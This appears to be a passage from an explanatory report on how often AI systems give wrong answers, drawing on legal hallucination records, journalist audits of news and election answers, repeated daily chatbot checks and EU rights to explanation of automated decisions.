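None of these numbers gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with a model's help or how many invented cases went unnoticed. The recorded count can rise while the number of errors falls. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 documents with invented cases in one year, and courts detect 5% of them, or 500. The next year they file 5,000 such documents, but courts check more carefully and detect 12%, or 600. The recorded count has risen by a fifth although the number of faulty documents has halved.

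This makes the actual trend unclear. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in the whole of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) describes research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and the third quarter of 2026. Both reports can be true if the first quarter was unusually bad. The decline may have occurred because lawyers are checking more, or because judges have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

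The records probably also underrepresent errors that are harder to detect. In an analysis of 3,609 errors that Legal Reader summarises, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist. Detecting a false quotation requires searching the text of the decision, and detecting a misrepresentation requires reading the decision and understanding the law. Misrepresented cases are therefore more likely to go unnoticed, and their true share may be well above 26%.

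Measuring an error rate requires asking a known number of questions and checking every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others that reported error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. Those rates come from a known number of questions, but they apply only to those questions and to the tools of that time.

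### News answers checked by journalists

In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen for difficulty. In total, 271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

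The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The figure closest to an error rate is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader. The most common problem was sourcing, with 31% of the answers giving no source or one that did not support what they claimed. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all the questions the broadcasters asked.

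The sourcing problems matter for verification because readers need the source to find the other errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as if it were news and linked to an unrelated Telegraph video. It attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page referred to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article. A Radio France journalist could recognise the programme at once, but most readers would have had to give up trying to trace the source.

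Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Some of the choices behind these rates favoured the assistants and others did not. The broadcasters temporarily removed the technical blocks that keep assistants off their websites. They also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. That broadcaster's journalists then judged how the assistants had treated its material. The broadcasters are not neutral, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want stricter rules for them. They checked that every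 significant problem was clearly documented, which should have reduced exaggeration but would not have found problems the journalists missed.

The models tested are also old by now. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in a first round that the BBC published in February 2025. When the audit came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

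### A repeat with the same average

A Polish readership research company repeated the audit with 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports significant problems in 46% of the answers, almost the same as the international result. The results for individual assistants matched less closely.

| Answers with a significant problem | EBU and BBC, 2025 | Polish repeat |
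|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| Average of the three | 47% | 46% |

With so few answers, the Polish average could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low. The differences for ChatGPT and Gemini are probably too large to be due to chance alone, and could come from the language, the date, the questions or the judges. Subject matter clearly made a difference, with problems in 33% of answers for national daily news, 60% for specialist magazines on topics such as health and gardening, and 67% for women's luxury magazines. The error rate from the international audit is therefore a poor guide for someone who uses an assistant mainly for gardening advice.

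Two audits of answers about the American elections of November 2026 disagreed much more. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of the answers, while the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1%. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the press agency AFP, which reported the first figure, did not say how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. The second audit also found that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, so the error rate varies considerably with the questions and the definition of an error.

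In one of the errors, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3, election day, as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The real deadline was a week earlier. A voter could have checked the date on an official website in a minute, but had no particular reason to. Anyone who relied on the answer might have discovered the mistake only when they could no longer get a ballot.

### The same question every day

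In all these audits, each broadcaster or researcher collected only one answer per question from each assistant, so the audits can't distinguish repeated errors from intermittent ones. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that none of the models repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

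TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that several chatbots, asked when England last won a major football trophy, answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A user who asked twice in the same week might have noticed the contradiction. Other errors were probably more consistent. For example, some chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for certain asylum seekers, a rate that had been out of date for over a year.

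A third kind of error became clear only from the calculation behind it. On August 4, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact-checkers found that this was the total up to August 1, 14,526, minus the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on August 1. Readers who see the two figures and their dates, not just the final number, can find the mistake without looking up the official statistics.

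### What users say

Surveys can reach people whose bad experiences never appear in a court decision or an incident log. Unreliability was the most frequent concern in a large study of Claude users that Huang and co-authors published at Anthropic in 2026. This shows that users are aware of the problem, but it doesn't measure how often the systems are wrong. People can only describe errors that they have noticed or heard about, so they don't report false answers that they have accepted as true.

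People also rely on models even when they know about the problem. The EBU report cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In an American survey cited by Infobae, two in five people had used AI tools to look for information about elections, but only 40% trusted the tools to tell them when, where and how to vote. Someone who doubts an assistant may still use it because it is quick, with or without checking the answer.

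### What the law gives affected people

Someone who is refused a bank loan is in a weaker position than any of these users, because the bank has the records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means.

The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the affected person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could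 be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court in charge, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that covers decisions even if they are not purely automated. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people for credit or select job applicants, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

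Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date arguably still holds. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and in practice many applicants may have to wait until the postponed rules apply.

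### Explaining a sampled decision

The Court's case concerned a credit score. A company that uses a fixed scoring formula can easily follow the Court's suggestion about different data, for example by saying that an applicant with €2,000 more income would have received the loan. With a language model, the answer may be a probability. Suppose a bank submits the same application to its model 100 times and the model recommends refusal 58 times, but only 20 times in 100 when the income is €2,000 higher. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that the extra income would have raised the chance of a favourable recommendation from 42% to 80%.

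This statement is concise and intelligible, and it is based on a test rather than the model's own rationale, which may omit what influenced the answer. But it also shows that the applicant might have got the loan if the bank had run the model once more. Telling the applicant about the role of chance may satisfy the duty to explain, but the applicant could still contest the refusal on the ground that chance should not decide such cases.

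A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by using the model only to read documents. If the model extracts the applicant's income and debts and a published rule determines the result, the bank can explain the rule exactly. The model may still misread a payslip, but the applicant knows what the payslip says and can correct the figure. A duty to explain is much easier to meet when the sampled output is a fact the affected person can check than when it is a judgement about that person.

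Where the model makes the recommendation, the bank would need more than a copy of the final text.

| Record | What someone can establish with it |
|---|---|
| The complete input, including hidden instructions and any documents the system looked up | The applicant can find a false or outdated fact |
| Every output, including those the bank discarded | An auditor can see whether staff repeated the request until they got the result they wanted |
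| The model version, settings, software and random seed | An auditor may be able to reproduce the output |
| Results of repeated runs with the same and with altered data | The bank can say how close the decision was and what would have changed it |
| What the employee saw, changed and decided | The applicant can learn what role the model played |

The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. It doesn't require them to repeat each request, and six months may be too short for an applicant who finds out later that the credit record was wrong. Keeping all the records for years conflicts with privacy, because they contain personal data. Anthropic's engineers ran into the same conflict when privacy rules kept them from seeing conversations they needed. A bank that rents its model would have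 to make the repeated runs on the day of the decision, because the provider may later withdraw that version.
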